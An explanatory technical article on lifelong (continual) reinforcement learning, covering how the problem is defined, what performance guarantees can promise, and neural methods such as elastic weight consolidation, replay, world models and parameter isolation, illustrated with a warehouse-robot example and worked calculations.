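# Lifelong reinforcement learning: neural methods, statistical models and what each can guarantee

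## What is lifelong reinforcement learning, and what would a guarantee about it say?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a program or a robot learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In lifelong reinforcement learning, the agent meets many problems one after another, or one problem whose conditions keep changing, and should use what it has learned without losing it. Many researchers call the same subject continual reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as one field, but reports that work labelled "lifelong" mostly aims at adapting quickly to new tasks, while work labelled "continual" mostly aims at not forgetting old ones.

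Both labels go back to the 1990s. Mark Ring posed the continual problem in his 1994 doctoral thesis. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) summarise his idea in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* as open-ended development, in which an agent builds ever more complex behaviour from skills it already has. Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell, who worked on robots, used the word "lifelong" for learners that gather knowledge on one problem and carry it to the next. Ring later proposed dropping nearly every assumption about the environment, leaving the agent only a stream of observations. Most experimenters have since restored some assumptions, because the unrestricted problem is very hard to study in controlled experiments.

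### A robot, its load and its floor

Take a robot that carries boxes across a warehouse. The standard model of its problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

- a set of states, here the robot's position and speed;
- a set of actions, here the power it sends to each wheel;
- a transition function p(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward r(s, a), say one point for a delivered box and a deduction for a collision;
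- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return from time t is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow, R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) and so on, and the agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected return. In a finite MDP, some fixed policy is at least as good as every other, so an agent that has found one has nothing left to learn.

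If the load then increases from 5 kg to 20 kg, or someone waxes the floor, the same power produces a different motion. The transition function has changed, and the best policy probably has too. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, note that simulators capture friction and mass poorly, and that wear alters a real robot's dynamics over time.

Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define a task as one stationary MDP, meaning one whose rules don't change. A light load on concrete is then one task, a heavy load on wax is another, and the robot faces a sequence of such tasks over its life. They also describe a second view, in which the physics never changes, and load and friction are parts of the state that the robot cannot see and has to infer. Both views fit the same events, but the first suggests a policy that the robot retrains after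 each change. The second suggests a policy that acts on a continually updated belief about load and friction, which is close to the approach of hierarchical Bayesian models.

### Three kinds of stream

How much anyone can promise about such a robot depends heavily on where its tasks come from.

The most convenient assumption is that each day's combination of load and floor is drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Guarantees for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning using PAC-Bayes Theory*, model an agent's life as a stream of tasks drawn from a task distribution. Under this assumption, past tasks are evidence about future ones, much as a random sample of voters is evidence about the electorate. Fifty days of work can then support a claim about the agent's performance on the fifty-first, averaged over the tasks that day might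 bring. The claim no longer holds if the distribution changes, for example because the warehouse starts shipping liquids.

Without a distribution, the tasks may come in any order that a benchmark designer, a customer or an opponent chooses, and past tasks are no evidence about future ones. Many tests of neural agents use a chosen sequence of tasks. *Continual World* (2021), a benchmark of robot-arm tasks, gives the agent one million steps on each task before the next begins. One can still claim that the agent performs the tasks it has already learned, or that it does nearly as well as some other learner would have done on the same sequence.

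The hardest case is a single unbroken life. Meinert and colleagues require that nobody tells the agent which task it faces or when a task ends, that nobody resets the world, and that the agent learns while it works. Resets matter because they can erase the consequences of a mistake, for example by recharging a battery or putting a fallen robot back on its wheels. Researchers who tune an algorithm's settings over complete lifetimes also give it information that an agent with one life could never have.

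In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) conclude that one cannot even estimate an expected return in this third case, because doing so would require running the life again from a similar start. They propose a measure called hindsight rationality. At each moment of the agent's life, it compares the agent's expected return over the next stretch of time with the return the agent would have expected had it changed its policy in some systematic way, such as switching to one fixed policy. The average of this difference over all the moments the agent has lived through is its average regret for that change. The agent is hindsight rational if its average regret goes to zero for every change in a chosen set.

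The measure is attractive because it needs almost no assumptions about the floor or the loads. Its weakness is that it evaluates the agent only in the situations the agent got itself into. Suppose the robot rolls off the loading ramp in its first hour and cannot get up. No other policy would earn more from where it lies, so its average regret shrinks towards zero and it passes. Bowling and Elelimy concede that the measure also cannot rank agents, because each agent meets its own sequence of situations.

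### When learning should never stop

Bowling and Elelimy also note that the field has no agreed definition of continual reinforcement learning. The leading candidate, from *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023), is that a problem belongs to the field if the best agents for it never stop learning.

The definition of "never stop" starts with a basis, a set of simple agents such as all the policies that one neural network can represent. A learning rule picks a member of the basis after each new piece of experience. An agent is a continual learning agent relative to that basis if there is no possible course of events after which it acts like one member forever. The problem is continual if every optimal agent is a continual learning agent.

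Abel and colleagues' main example is a grid world that switches among several hidden MDPs, with a probability of 0.001 at each step. The agent sees its location but not which MDP is in force. They ran two versions of Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state, on ten such MDPs. One version kept a constant learning rate of 0.1, while the other gradually lowered its rate to zero. Over 250 runs, the version that kept learning collected more reward, which they call unsurprising.

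Awkwardly, whether a problem counts as continual under this definition depends on the basis. If the warehouse robot has only policies that react to position and speed, the best agent has to readjust them after every change of load. If it also has policies with a memory, which can judge the load from the first metre of travel, one fixed policy may work for every box, in which case the same warehouse no longer poses a continual problem. Abel and colleagues prove that such a change of basis is available in all but special cases. They reply that memory and computing power usually determine the basis in practice. That seems right for most robots, but it means that whether a problem is continual depends partly on the agent's resources. They also prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a given agent will ever settle, so the definition can't serve as a routine test on a deployed system.

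The definition does not mention forgetting. Behdin and colleagues insist on separating a continual problem, where the world makes endless adaptation worthwhile, from the difficulties of a particular method, such as a neural network that overwrites its old skills. A program that plays checkers, a provably solved game, does not benefit from further learning, however well it can learn.

### Stability, plasticity and the scores

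Those problems still determine whether a lifelong learner is useful. A neural network normally stores all its skills in the same weights, so learning to handle a heavy load on wax can undo what it learned about a light load on concrete. A large loss of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting. The opposite failure is loss of plasticity, in which earlier learning gradually makes the network less able to learn new tasks. Methods that reduce forgetting can also make new learning harder. Elastic weight consolidation, for instance, penalises changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Researchers call this tension the stability–plasticity dilemma.

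Meinert and colleagues point out that an agent can appear stable because it has stopped updating, because it replays all its past experience, or because it keeps a separate model for each task. The first agent no longer learns, and the other two need storage or computation that grows without limit. Pan and colleagues therefore add scalability as a third thing to balance. It is also unclear how much stability is desirable. Khetarpal and colleagues mention a person who learned tennis when young and plays badly decades later for lack of practice, which is hardly a defect in that person's learning.

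The usual scores measure all this. Suppose the robot's score is the share of boxes it delivers. It learns task 1 (the light load on concrete) and scores 0.9. It then learns task 2 (the heavy load on wax) and scores 0.8. When it is tested again on task 1, it scores 0.5.

- Average performance is the mean of the final scores, (0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.65.
- Forgetting is the drop on the earlier task, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.
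- Backward transfer is the same change with the opposite sign, −0.4. It would be positive if practice with heavy loads had made the robot better with light ones.
- Forward transfer measures how far earlier tasks speed up a later one. If the robot averages 0.6 over its training on task 2, and a robot that starts from scratch averages 0.5, forward transfer is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

Even with two tasks, the forgetting score depends on the convention used. Pan and colleagues average forgetting over every task except the last, which the agent has had no time to forget, and get 0.4. *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) divides by the full number of tasks, which gives 0.2 for the same robot. Pan and colleagues also count an improvement on an old task as zero forgetting, whereas *Continual World* allows negative values, so a gain on one task can offset a loss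 on another. Measuring forward transfer requires an extra training run from scratch for every task. *CORA* (2021), another benchmark, avoids these runs by using a different measure, which compares the agent's score on a task before any training on it with the score of random behaviour.

The scores also need to be read together. A robot that learns both tasks to 0.65 and stays at that level has the same average as the one above but no forgetting, and a robot that never learns anything also has no forgetting. The scores lose some of their meaning when learning is continuous. *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025) notes that forgetting and forward transfer are not well defined when the boundaries between tasks are blurry, and *CORA* concedes that an agent in the real world would not pause for an evaluation.

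### A guarantee is one thing, a readable model another

All these scores describe a finished run, but anyone deploying a learning system wants to know how the next one will go. Behdin and colleagues report that the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a matching algorithm in 2021 that kept learning from live rides and brought in over $30 million a year in additional revenue. Its developers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and before the global launch they relied on extensive switchback experiments, which alternate the old and new algorithms in the same market. Such experiments provide evidence from trials, whereas a performance guarantee is a proof that, under stated assumptions, the return, the regret (the reward lost compared with acting optimally), the amount of experience needed or the forgetting stays within a stated limit.

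The most common form of guarantee is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy comes within ε of the best possible return after N episodes. For a finite MDP with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives SAH³/ε² as the sharpest known growth rate of N, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 states, 4 actions, 50 steps per episode, at most one point per step and a tolerance of 5 points out of 50, that comes to about two million episodes, all with the same load on the same floor. If the load changes every hundred episodes, the theorem is still true, but the robot never gets enough episodes with one load to benefit from it.

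Guarantees also differ in which mistakes they allow. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) shows that a PAC algorithm may fall short by ε/2 in every episode forever, and that an algorithm with low regret may still make the worst possible choice infinitely often, as long as these episodes become rare enough. In drug treatment, the first could mean many mild side effects and the second a few severe complications. The paper proposes a stronger guarantee, uniform-PAC, which limits the number of mistakes of every size at once. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) takes a more practical approach. Before each episode, its algorithms output a bound on the return of the policy about to run, so that a person can intervene if the bound is too low.

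A guarantee about a policy doesn't require anyone to understand the policy. An interpretable model is one whose parts have a meaning that a person can state and check. People often confuse interpretability with having a guarantee, perhaps because simple statistical models sometimes offer both, but a model can have either one without the other. For example, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the expected loss of policies drawn from a learned distribution. The proof holds even when the policies' parameters are the weights of a neural network and nobody can say what any one weight does.

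In the reverse case, the warehouse robot has a model with two numbers, load and friction, which it estimates from its own acceleration, and a rule that halves its speed when friction falls below 0.3. A supervisor can read both numbers and check the load by putting the box on a scale. But nobody has proved anything about the robot's deliveries. If the floor slopes, the friction estimate includes the effect of the slope and is therefore wrong, though it is just as easy to read.

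The complaint that neural agents are "black boxes" therefore covers two worries, that no one can understand how they work inside and that no one can guarantee how they will behave. A proof addresses only the second. It may be enough for a manager deciding whether to buy the robot, but it is little help to an engineer trying to find out why the robot dropped a box. A readable model helps the engineer, and it can also help the manager indirectly, because an assumption about kilograms is easier to check than one about network weights.

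Suppose a vendor promises that, with 95% probability, the robot's average delivery rate on new tasks will be at least 0.7. A buyer needs four pieces of information to evaluate this promise.

- The quantity bounded. An average of 0.7 is compatible with perfect work on seven floors out of ten and total failure on the other three, and it leaves open how the robot does on old tasks. A promise of "at least 0" would be vacuous, because no outcome could break it.
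- The assumptions. This promise probably needs new tasks to come from the same distribution as the training tasks.
- The probability, and what it ranges over. Here 95% would normally refer to the random draw of training tasks and experience: of all robots trained this way, up to one in twenty may break the promise. It does not mean that 95% of days go well. In a Bayesian guarantee the probability may instead range over a prior distribution on the problems themselves, in which case it is only as good as the prior.
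- Whether anyone can check the assumptions. Steier describes a test for models that assume linear structure: fit them to data from random behaviour, and see whether their errors on fresh data grow with the length of the episode. Another common condition, Bellman completeness (roughly, that one step of look-ahead never leads outside the class of functions the learner can represent), is by his account rarely checkable in practice. The assumption of a fixed task distribution falls somewhere between. The warehouse's records can show that it has already failed, but they cannot show that it will hold next year.

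## How do neural methods learn new tasks without losing old ones?

The warehouse robot's delivery rate on light loads fell from 0.9 to 0.5 while it practised with heavy ones. This happened because of the rule by which neural networks learn.

### Why new training overwrites old weights

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by means of many adjustable numbers, its weights. A loss function L measures how badly the network does with weights θ, and gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

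θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η is the step size, and L is the loss on task B while the robot practises that task. The formula doesn't include task A, so nothing in it prevents a step from ruining the robot's performance on A.

Even a model with two weights can forget an old task. Suppose a robot sets its wheel power to w₁ + w₂x, where x is 0 for a light box and 1 for a heavy one. Light boxes need a power of 1 and heavy boxes need a power of 3. Practice with light boxes leaves the weights at (1, 0). The robot then handles only heavy boxes, with the loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 3)². The gradient of this loss is the same for both weights, so gradient descent raises both by the same amount and stops at (2, 1). Heavy boxes now get the right power, but light boxes get 2, twice what they need. The weights (1, 2) would have worked for both loads, but their loss on heavy boxes is the same as that of (2, 1).

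The two tasks in this example are compatible, so the problem is catastrophic forgetting rather than interference. Interference occurs when no single setting of the network serves both tasks well. In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018), Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues illustrate it with a person who has to drive on the left in one country and on the right in another. To measure the two effects separately, they trained separate networks on each of three tasks in DMLab, a set of simulated 3D environments, another network on all three at once, and another on the three in rotation. The network that trained on all three at once did slightly better than the separate networks, so there was little interference. The network that trained in rotation collected only a little over half as much reward from the same amount of experience, because it kept overwriting skills it had room to hold.

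In supervised learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, shuffling the examples of all tasks together is an easy way to prevent forgetting. A reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data, and only from its current task, so it needs another way to find weights like (1, 2).

### Penalties on weight change

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, developed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which pulls each weight toward its old value, and pulls harder on weights that matter more to the old task. They expected to find a good solution for the new task close to the old one, because large networks usually have many weight settings that solve a given task equally well.

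The stiffness of the springs comes from an approximate application of Bayes' rule. Let D_A and D_B be the data from the two tasks, and assume that they are independent. Then

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B)

The left side is the quantity to maximise, the probability of the weights given all the data. On the right, the first term is the negative of the loss on task B, and the last does not depend on θ. The middle term is the posterior after task A, which contains all the relevant information about task A and serves as the prior for task B.

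For a neural network this posterior has no usable formula, so EWC fits a Gaussian to it. At the posterior's peak θ*, where training on task A ended, the slope is zero. To second order, the log posterior near the peak is therefore a constant minus ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*), which is the logarithm of a Gaussian with mean θ* and precision (inverse covariance) H. This step is the Laplace approximation. Strictly, as *Continual Learning With Quasi-Newton Methods* (2025) sets out, H is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the old loss. For a network with a million weights it has a trillion entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal and fills it with Fisher information:

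F_i = average of (∂ log π(a | s) / ∂θ_i)²

For a policy π, the average runs over the states it visits and the actions it takes. F_i is large if a small change in weight i changes the action probabilities a lot. Near a minimum it equals the second derivative of the loss, but it takes only first derivatives to compute, and it is never negative. The loss for task B becomes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

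and each gradient step gains a pull of λF_i(θ_i − θ*_i) back towards the old value. Taken literally, the derivation sets λ to 1. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tuned it by search.

Suppose task A left two weights at (0, 0) with Fisher values of 10 and 0.1. The loss on task B is half the squared distance to (1, 1), and λ is 1. EWC then minimises

½(θ₁ − 1)² + ½(θ₂ − 1)² + ½(10θ₁² + 0.1θ₂²)

Setting the derivatives to zero gives θ₁ = 1/(1 + 10) ≈ 0.09 and θ₂ = 1/(1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91, so the important weight hardly moves and the unimportant one moves most of the way to 1. The loss on task A rises by 0.083, whereas plain gradient descent would have ended at (1, 1) and raised it by 5.05. However, the loss on task B stays at 0.42 instead of falling to zero. Equal penalties of average strength on the two weights would have been worse for both tasks. The weights would stop at about (0.17, 0.17), raising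 the loss on task A by 0.14 and leaving the loss on task B at 0.70.

In this example EWC gives exactly the same answer as training on both tasks at once, because the old loss is assumed to be quadratic with diagonal curvature, meaning that the effect of moving one weight on the loss does not depend on the others. Real networks violate both conditions. Suppose the old loss is ½(θ₁ + θ₂)², so that only the sum of the weights matters. Both diagonal entries of the curvature matrix are 1, so the EWC penalty around (0, 0) is ½(θ₁² + θ₂²). This penalty is 1 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1), but the true loss is 2 at the first point and 0 at the second. EWC therefore penalizes a harmless move as much as a damaging one. In his note *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2017), Ferenc Huszár describes the penalty as a locally correct proxy for the old loss. He adds that with finite data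 the Laplace approximation tends to understate the posterior's uncertainty.

The derivation is even less exact in reinforcement learning, because it treats the loss as the log-probability of a fixed set of data, whereas a network that learns action values fits targets that depend on its own current estimates. EWC also protects the old policy's action probabilities equally in every state, regardless of how much reward a mistake there would lose.

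Kirkpatrick and colleagues did get elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to work on Atari video games. They trained a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action from the screen, on ten games in sequence, and scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. Without EWC's penalty, the total over all ten games stayed below 1, and with it the agent learned to play several. The agent had other help: a separate model inferred which game was being played, each game had its own replay memory and a few weights of its own, and a penalty took effect only after 20 million frames of a game. Supplying the true name of the game improved the results only modestly, so EWC can work without task labels if another model identifies the task. It still needs a signal when a task ends, because that is when it computes the Fisher values and records the anchor.

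Each finished task leaves two extra numbers per weight, its anchor and its Fisher value. The springs also accumulate, and after enough tasks they hold the network so tightly that it cannot learn new ones. (Loss of plasticity can also occur without any such penalty.) Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, dealt with both problems by using two networks. In the "progress" phase an active network learns the new task with no penalty at all, and can read the features of a second network, the knowledge base, whose weights do not change. In the "compress" phase the knowledge base learns to imitate the active network while a penalty protects its older skills. It minimises

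average KL(π_new ‖ π_base) + ½ Σ γF*_i (θ_i − θ_old,i)²

where the KL divergence measures how far the knowledge base's action probabilities are from the active network's. Afterwards the running Fisher values become F* ← γF* + F_new, and the anchor moves to the latest weights. Storage stays constant however many tasks arrive. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes old tasks fade on purpose: with γ = 0.9, a task from ten tasks ago counts for about a third of its original weight. The method needs to know when the task changes but not which task it is, and Schwarz and colleagues suggest that a shift in the pattern of rewards could signal the change.

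Moving the anchor does no harm when the losses are quadratic. In the worked example, the two losses add up to a quadratic bowl centred exactly at (0.09, 0.91), and its curvatures, 11 and 1.1, are the sums of the Fisher values for tasks A and B. In a real network, the curvature measured at the old weights is out of date at the new ones, and Schwarz and colleagues report that the network remembers older tasks less well as a result.

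Recent work on supervised learning suggests that the Bayesian derivation contributes less to EWC's success than one might think. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025), Gido van de Ven observes that most continual learning code computes the Fisher values even more crudely than the "empirical" shortcut that optimisation specialists already advise against. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) replaces the Fisher values with the running average of squared gradients that common optimisers already keep, which takes almost no extra computation. This substitute did slightly better than the Fisher values in all three of the paper's continual learning tests, and both did much better than penalising changes to all weights equally. EWC seems to depend more on a rough ranking of which weights matter than on an accurate posterior. The substitute version is the clearest recent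 candidate to succeed the original, although its tests were supervised and supplied the identity of the task. In a replication also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirm on handwritten digits that EWC forgets much less than plain training and learns new tasks a little less efficiently.

### Replaying the past

A more direct way to prevent forgetting is to keep old experience and continue training on it. The network then learns from a mixture of tasks, as if they had been shuffled together. In the two-weight example, this leads straight to (1, 2).

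Replay takes more care in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, because the stored actions come from an older version of the policy. If the agent treated them as its own recent choices, it would misjudge how good its current policy is. CLEAR, the method of Rolnick and colleagues, corrects for this with importance weights. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.5 and the current policy would choose it with probability 0.1, the weight is 0.2, so the experience counts a fifth as much. CLEAR caps the weights so that a few rare actions cannot dominate the update. This weighting scheme, called V-Trace, was already used to correct for small delays in distributed training.

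CLEAR trains an actor-critic agent, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates future reward. Half of each batch is usually new experience and half is old. Both halves contribute the ordinary reinforcement learning losses, and the old half adds two more terms:

θ ← θ − η∇[L_RL(new) + L_RL(old) + 0.01 KL(μ ‖ π_θ) + 0.005 (V_θ − V_old)²]

Here μ is the action probabilities that the agent recorded during the original experience, and V_old is its estimate of future reward at that point. The two extra terms, called behavioural cloning, keep the network's outputs in old situations close to what they were. In the DMLab tests, replay alone prevented most of the forgetting, and cloning prevented much of the rest. Training only on replayed experience also prevented forgetting, but the agent then did worse on a task introduced late in the sequence, because that task made up only a small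 part of the memory.

CLEAR needs no task labels or boundaries, but it must store past observations, actions, rewards and network outputs in a memory. Once the memory is full, CLEAR uses reservoir sampling to keep its contents a uniform random sample of all experience so far. If the memory has room for n episodes, the agent stores the t-th episode with probability n/t, replacing a random older one. Rolnick and colleagues tried memories of 450 million, 50 million and 5 million frames on a run of 900 million. Only the smallest, which kept about one frame in 200, led to some forgetting. On a sequence of Atari games, CLEAR did slightly better than Progress & Compress and much better than EWC, although both of those were given the task boundaries.

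The sample is exactly uniform, but that does not make the tasks equally represented. In *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2022) trained an agent for 0.4 million steps on one task, then 2.4 million on another, with a memory that held 0.4 million steps. A uniform sample then contains about 14% of its steps from the first task, and the agent forgot that task almost as much as if the memory had kept only the latest experience. They also noticed an imbalance caused by episode length. An agent that has mastered a task finishes its episodes quickly, while its first attempts at the next task run long, so each new episode displaces several old ones.

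Shared replay also fails when two tasks contradict each other. *Same State, Different Task* (2021) notes that the memory may then contain the same state and action with different rewards. Suppose the warehouse reassigns a loading bay, so that deliveries there bring a deduction instead of a point. Replaying the old deliveries teaches the robot to keep making them. No sampling rule can fix this unless the robot can observe which rewards currently apply.

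Kessler and colleagues feed the memory into a world model, a network that learns to predict the next observation and reward from past observations and actions. Their agent, Continual-Dreamer, builds on an existing algorithm called DreamerV2 and repeats three steps:

1. It trains the world model on episodes from the memory, which covers all tasks so far.
2. It trains the policy on imagined episodes that the world model generates from remembered starting points.
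3. It runs the policy in the current task and adds the new episodes to the memory by reservoir sampling.

An optional bonus rewards the agent for going where several copies of the prediction network disagree, which steers it towards what it has not yet learned. This replaces the exploration schedules that other methods restart at every task change, so the agent does not need task labels or boundaries. Imagined practice also greatly reduces the real practice needed. On three grid-world tasks, DreamerV2 did about as well with 0.75 million steps per task as CLEAR did with ten times as many. Kessler and colleagues assume that no two tasks share a state, which excludes the reassigned loading bay. Their agent had trouble when they broke this assumption by changing only the goals. Enlarging the memory further reduced forgetting but made the hardest new tasks harder to learn.

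Continual-Dreamer was designed in the hope that if the world model remembers old tasks, the policy will too. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, tested each component separately on four grid-world tasks learned in sequence, with a memory that never discarded anything. On the task that the agent always forgot, the world model could tell rewarded steps from unrewarded ones as well at the end as it could just after training. The actor still forgot the task, and its scores fell to between 0.25 and 0.51 out of 1.

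Nijjer then froze the world model and tried to recover the lost skill using only imagined episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in all three runs. Imitation succeeded in all three: the actor generated imagined episodes, the world model scored them, and the actor learned to copy the best quarter. The world model had therefore kept the knowledge needed for the skill, but ordinary reinforcement learning had failed to turn it into behaviour. Nijjer's remedy, dream rehearsal, applies the imitation procedure during training, making 50 updates for each old task after every 2,000 steps of a new one. All three runs then kept all four tasks, while none did with replay alone.

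Dream rehearsal is the most interesting successor to Continual-Dreamer so far, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from one author's preprint, with three runs per method in small grid worlds. Copying successful real episodes from the memory also kept all four tasks in every run, though it scored 0.68 on the hardest task, against 0.82 for dream rehearsal. Dreams also need careful grading. An early version kept counting imagined reward after the imagined episode had ended, which made one task unstable. Nijjer describes the method as free of task labels, and the agent receives none, but the algorithm keeps a separate library of episodes for each earlier phase, so it needs a signal when a phase ends. The work per training round grows with the number of tasks, and the memory keeps growing as long as the agent runs.

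### Separate weights for each task

All the methods so far let old weights move and try to limit the damage. The alternative is to stop changing them. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, give every task its own network, which they call a column. When a task ends they freeze its column, and the next task trains a fresh one that can also read the layers of the earlier columns. Layer i of column k computes

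h_i⁽ᵏ⁾ = f(W_i⁽ᵏ⁾ h_{i−1}⁽ᵏ⁾ + Σ_{j<k} U_i⁽ᵏ:ʲ⁾ h_{i−1}⁽ʲ⁾)

where f is a fixed nonlinear function. Gradient descent adjusts only the new column's own weights W and its incoming connections U. No connection leads from a new column back to an old one, so nothing that happens later can alter an old column's output. The new column can still use what the old ones have learned. After training on the video game Pong, a network that moved on to a mirror-image version reused the layers that detect the ball and paddle, and relearned mainly the layer that decides how to move.

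The network grows with each new task, and much of the added capacity goes unused. Ten tasks need ten columns and 45 sets of connections between pairs of columns, while a hundred tasks need a hundred columns and 4,950 sets. Rusu and colleagues compress these connections, but Schwarz and colleagues still describe the growth as quadratic in the number of tasks.

PackNet exploits this kind of waste. Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, start with one network and train it on the first task. They then set a fixed share of its weights to zero, typically the smallest 50% or 75% in each layer, and retrain the survivors briefly to recover the lost accuracy. The survivors are now frozen. The next task trains the weights that pruning released, with the frozen ones still in place as useful features, and the cycle repeats. In effect the update rule is ordinary gradient descent multiplied by a mask:

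θ_i ← θ_i − η m_i ∂L_new/∂θ_i, with m_i = 0 for frozen weights and 1 for free ones

To run an old task, the network switches off all weights that later tasks added. For this it only needs to store, for each weight, which task first used it. This takes little storage. Mallya and Lazebnik fitted four image classification tasks into 595 megabytes, while separate networks took 2,173. But the network eventually runs out of free weights. If each task releases 75% of the weights it used, about 42% of the network is still free after three tasks and under 6% after ten. Later tasks also have to work with the weights that earlier tasks kept, which they can't change. Mallya and Lazebnik tested the procedure only on image classification, but it doesn't depend on that kind of task.

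With both methods, an old policy given the right task label produces exactly the same action probabilities as when it was frozen, however many tasks follow and however different they are. This guarantee does not depend on quadratic losses or representative samples, but it does require freezing everything the policy depends on. PackNet therefore also fixes the biases and the running averages that some networks use to rescale their signals. When Nijjer froze the actor but let the world model that supplied its inputs keep learning without replay, the old skill disappeared almost completely.

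Freezing preserves a policy's output but not necessarily its return. If the warehouse floor wears smooth, a frozen policy sends the same power to the wheels as before, and the robot delivers fewer boxes. A frozen policy also cannot benefit from later learning, so backward transfer is zero at best. Pruning before the freeze also reduces accuracy slightly. In Mallya and Lazebnik's tests, removing half the weights raised the error on the first task from 28.4% to 29.3%, where it stayed.

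The agent also needs to know which task it is facing. A scale at the loading bay could tell the robot which load policy to use, but the robot would have no such signal that someone had waxed the floor. It would have to guess, and a wrong guess would select the wrong policy, however well that policy had been preserved. Nijjer built a 2026 version of the frozen approach with an automatic router, which compares what the agent sees with typical observations from each task and picks the matching snapshot of the actor. The router was almost always right, but only three of five runs kept every task above the pass mark, because the snapshot for the hardest task was barely good enough when it was stored.

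### Shared factors, task-specific coefficients

A middle way is to share most of the numbers and give each task only a few of its own. Mendez, Wang and Eaton (2020), in *Lifelong Policy Gradient Learning of Factored Policies for Faster Training Without Forgetting*, write the policy weights for task t as

θ⁽ᵗ⁾ = L s⁽ᵗ⁾

where L is a matrix with d rows, one per policy weight, and k columns, and s⁽ᵗ⁾ is a vector of k coefficients. (L here is a matrix, not a loss.) Each column of L is a reusable ingredient of a policy, and s⁽ᵗ⁾ is the recipe for one task. They call the algorithm LPG-FTW, short for "lifelong PG: faster training without forgetting", where PG stands for policy gradient.

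Suppose policies with three weights are built from two columns, (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). The recipe (1, 0) gives the weights (1, 0, 2), and the recipe (0.5, 2) gives (0.5, 2, 3). If a later task changes the second column to (0, 1, 2), the first policy does not change, because its recipe does not use that column. The second policy becomes (0.5, 2, 5), which may perform better or worse than before.

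LPG-FTW alternates between two updates. While the agent practises a new task, L stays fixed and only the recipe changes:

s⁽ᵗ⁾ = the s that maximises J⁽ᵗ⁾(Ls) − μ‖s‖₁

J⁽ᵗ⁾ is the expected return on the task, and the second term pushes unneeded coefficients to zero. The agent searches among combinations of ingredients it already has, which is usually faster than starting from nothing. The second update, in the simplest version at the end of the task, revises L so that all the recipes still work. The agent can't replay the old tasks, so for each one it uses a quadratic approximation of the return around the policy it had when that task ended. The L that maximises the average of these approximations, less a penalty on large entries, has a closed form:

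vec(L) = A⁻¹b

where vec(L) is the columns of L stacked into one vector, and A and b are running sums of slope and curvature information to which every finished task contributes. At the very start there are no ingredients to combine, so each of the first k tasks learns a correction of its own, which becomes a new column.

The curvature in A comes from the Fisher information, as in EWC, but is not restricted to a diagonal. LPG-FTW can therefore be seen as a more flexible penalty method, because conflicting tasks can use different combinations of the shared components instead of having to share the same weights. In six sets of simulated walking and running tasks, with varied gravity or body shape, LPG-FTW showed no forgetting, while EWC forgot in five of the six.

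Mendez and colleagues prove that the changes in L shrink in proportion to 1/t as tasks accumulate, and that L approaches a stationary point of the approximate objective. The theorem assumes, among other things, that tasks are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The guarantee is modest because a stationary point need not be the best L, the objective uses quadratic approximations instead of the true returns, and the theorem doesn't limit how much performance on any one task can fall. The theorem is consistent with the results on Meta-World, a set of varied tasks for a simulated robot arm. LPG-FTW forgot a little with ten tasks and nothing with 48, when L had had time to settle. The abstract's claim that the method "completely avoids" catastrophic forgetting is therefore slightly too strong.

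LPG-FTW needs a task label both to train and to act, because the label determines which recipe the agent uses. Each new task requires only k more numbers, but the matrix A is much larger, with dk rows and dk columns. For large networks, Mendez and colleagues suggest approximating A, for instance by keeping only the diagonal of each task's curvature matrix.

### What ten tasks cost to store

The storage figures below are simple arithmetic for a policy of one million weights after ten tasks, with k = 5 for LPG-FTW. They leave out temporary working memory.

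| Method | Numbers to store | What the agent must be told |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 21 million with a separate penalty per task, 3 million if the penalties are merged | When a task ends; which task it is, if the network has task-specific parts |
| Progress & Compress | About 4 million, plus the connections between the two networks | When a task ends |
| CLEAR | 1 million, plus the replay memory | Nothing |
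| Continual-Dreamer | 1 million, plus the world model and the replay memory | Nothing |
| Progressive networks | 10 million, plus 45 sets of connections | When a task ends, and which task to perform |
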